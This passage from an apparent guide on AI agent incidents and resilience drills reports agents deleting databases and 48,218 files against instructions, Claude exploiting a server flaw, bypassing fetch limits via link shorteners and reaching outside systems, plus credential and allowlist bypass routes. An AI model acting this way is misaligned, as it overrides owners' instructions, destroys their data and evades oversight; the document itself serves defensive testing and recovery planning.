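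The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 descriptions of software tools. Two tables vanished because the outdated migrations did not include them. Backups and other sources restored part of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the rest of the site.

A filter that blocks commands containing "delete" or "drop" would have let this command through, but a database role without permission to drop tables would have stopped it.

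### The 48,218 deleted files

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that in September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a "mirror", a project copy used to test repairs, and to leave the originals alone. This was the last of eleven tasks, and the first ten had gone well.

The existing script could not update the mirror, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another place on the disk, and the script followed them into the live project. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*).

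The script also damaged the project's Git folder. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were gone, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. The accounts report no recovery. They rest on one now-deleted Reddit post, and nobody has independently confirmed how much was lost.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run directly on Windows. Even a working sandbox would have helped only if it had made the live project read-only.

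### Real websites in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own fetch tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

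Anthropic rates the impact as minimal and notified the agencies, but it withholds the names and many details, so outsiders cannot check that rating. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

### What five incidents can show

| Incident | Loss | Recovery | Safeguard that failed |
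|---|---|---|---|
| **Replit** | Contacts for about 1,200 executives | Rollback | *Absent:* separate production database |
| **PocketOS** | Production database, with over 30 hours of disruption | Old backup, then the full data | *Misconfigured:* token permissions. *Bypassed:* deletion delay |
| **Personal website** | Contents of 22 tables | Partial | *Absent:* disposable test database and limited role |
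| **Windows project** | 48,218 files and Git history | None reported | *Absent:* write protection and a copy elsewhere |
| **Anthropic's tests and internal use** | Minimal, by its own account | No data loss reported | *Bypassed:* fetch limits and access restrictions |

These incidents became public because someone chose to report them, and nobody knows how many similar tasks ended well. We therefore can't use them to estimate how often agents destroy data or to compare the safety of products. The agents' own explanations are also weak evidence of what caused the failures. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model generates such explanations after the event, and they may not describe the cause.

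A single case can still disprove a claim that something cannot happen. Instructions failed to stop the agent in three of the five cases: Lemkin's freeze, PocketOS's rule against destructive commands, and the request to leave the original files alone. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, the data was recoverable even though its owner had reason to think it was lost.

The sample also over-represents dramatic failures, such as an emptied database, which people notice within minutes. A table with slightly wrong totals may never make the news, so a drill should include errors that nobody would notice at once.

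### Six drills

A drill needs a disposable copy of the system with the same permission rules as production. Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* that Claude deleted a developer's real home directory during such a test in August 2026. The copy must therefore have credentials that production does not accept.

| Drill | Expected outcome |
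|---|---|
| List every credential and route the agent can reach, and try each | None changes production without passing the safeguards |
| Kill the taxi pipeline after it writes A but before it writes B | Readers still get the old A and B, and a rerun produces correct tables without duplicates |
| Deliver the result of a payment call twice | The payment service records one payment |
| Let two agents read one customer record, then both change it | Both changes survive, or the database rejects the later one |
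| Submit fares grouped by the wrong neighbourhood | The verifier rejects them but accepts the correct table |
| Restore a backup against the clock | The application works again within the company's time limit |

### List every credential and route

The search should start from the agent's environment, because the agent at PocketOS found its token in a file unrelated to its task. For the taxi pipeline, it might turn up the following (invented) items:

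| Item | What it permits | What it bypasses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's Bauplan key | Creating branches and running pipelines | Nothing | Keep it |
| A storage key in an old debugging script | Overwriting A's files | Catalog and verifier | Revoke it |
| An engineer's key in a settings file | Merging into production | Verifier | Move it out of reach |
| A cloud login saved in the browser | Deleting the storage account | All checks on the pipeline | Run the agent under a separate user account |

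The team should then try every way of requesting each dangerous operation, including the dashboard, the command line and the API. Testing only Railway's dashboard would have revealed the 48-hour delay but not how the API handled the same request.

Teams should also test network limits by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a connection was possible, but this search missed a set of connected runs, including one of the four cases.

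The attempts should include redirects and allowed services. In the Claude Cowork case, the upload went through because the service was on the allowlist (InfoQ, 2026). A tester can try to upload a harmless file to an outside account on each allowed service, and the proxy should block it. It makes sense to repeat these tests with each new model, since a stronger one may find routes that an earlier one missed.

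### Cause the other failures

Killing the taxi pipeline once tests only one moment, so the team should repeat the drill at random points, including during the merge. During each drill, another program can join A to B every second and compare their totals to catch brief mismatches. The team should also open a new branch from the failed run's leftovers and try to merge it, because analysis of the Alloy model showed that the leftovers can reach production that way.

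To simulate the duplicate result, a small program between the agent and a test payment service can send the same reply twice. It should also drop a reply after the service has made the payment, since lost replies were the hardest fault in Atomix's tests. The drill passes or fails based on the service's own records, not on how many times the agent called the tool.

Two agents working at normal speed may never overlap, so the drill has to pause both after they have read the record. Suppose one agent then changes a customer's address, and the other writes back its copy of the whole row with a new loyalty tier. If the database accepts both writes and the second restores the old address, the system has failed the drill, even though neither agent received an error.

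Someone other than the verifier's author should choose the error in the wrong change. A table that groups fares by drop-off neighbourhood is a good first test because its grand total is still correct. The team must also run the correct table through the verifier, because otherwise a verifier that rejects everything would pass the test. If the verifier accepts a wrong table, the team adds a condition to it and keeps the table as a permanent test.

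A colleague who did not set up the backups should carry out the restore drill from the written instructions, without the agent's help. The drill measures how long the restore takes, from when someone reports the loss until a person confirms that the application works on the restored data. It also measures how old the restored data is. At PocketOS, the newest backup that Crane could restore himself was three months old.

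### Why rollback is not recovery

A rollback also undoes correct changes. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback affects the "entire development environment", including the user's own edits. For a live business, the lost data can include customers' orders.

Suppose an online shop makes a backup at 02:00. At 10:00, an agent deletes 3,000 orders that it mistakes for duplicates, and staff notice four hours later. Customers keep ordering throughout, and after 10:00 staff correct the addresses on 80 of the remaining orders. The figures are invented:

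| Time | Event | Orders in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The shop makes a backup | 50,000 |
| 09:59 | Customers have placed 400 more orders | 50,400 |
| 10:00 | The agent deletes 3,000 orders | 47,400 |
| 14:00 | Customers have placed another 250 orders, and staff notice the loss | 47,650 |

Without the deletion, the shop would have 50,650 orders. The ways of repairing the database give very different results:

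| Repair | Orders afterwards | Orders missing | Address corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the 02:00 backup | 50,000 | 650 | 80 |
| Return to the state at 09:59 | 50,400 | 250 | 80 |
| Copy only the deleted orders back from 09:59 | 50,650 | 0 | 0 |

The last repair starts by restoring the 09:59 state to a separate database, which requires the backup and a log of later changes. A fixed program then copies the 3,000 orders into the live database. The program needs a list of the exact rows the agent deleted, because staff may have deleted other orders for good reasons. If the agent has its own database account and the database logs deletions by account, that deletion log provides the list.

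A restored database can have the correct row count and still cause duplicate shipments. A customer whose order vanished at 10:00 may have ordered again at 11:00, and the warehouse would ship both orders if the first were restored. Someone has to contact these customers or compare the orders before the warehouse ships them.

Errors can also spread to other systems. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* gives the example of an agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. The sales forecast changes, another program reassigns staff, and a salesperson adds notes from a customer meeting. Restoring the old sales record could erase the notes and leave the forecast and staffing wrong. HYCU sells backup software, so it benefits from this argument, but the shop's figures support the same conclusion.

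### Keep backups behind separate credentials

A backup offers little protection if the credential that can delete the data can also delete the backup. At PocketOS, one request removed the database and left its owner without access to recent backups. In the Windows project, the only Git history was inside the folder that the script emptied.

The program that makes backups should be able to add new ones but not delete or overwrite old ones. Deleting a backup should require an account that neither the agent nor the production system can use, and should take effect only after a waiting period. Railway's 48-hour wait may be too short, since a deletion on Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, when a small company may have nobody at work.

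Read access to backups should also be restricted, because a backup of the shop contains every customer's details and an agent that can read it can get around the permissions on the live database. A person should hold the credential for restoring it. During the drill, the tester can try to read and delete a backup with every credential found in the agent's environment, and each attempt should fail.
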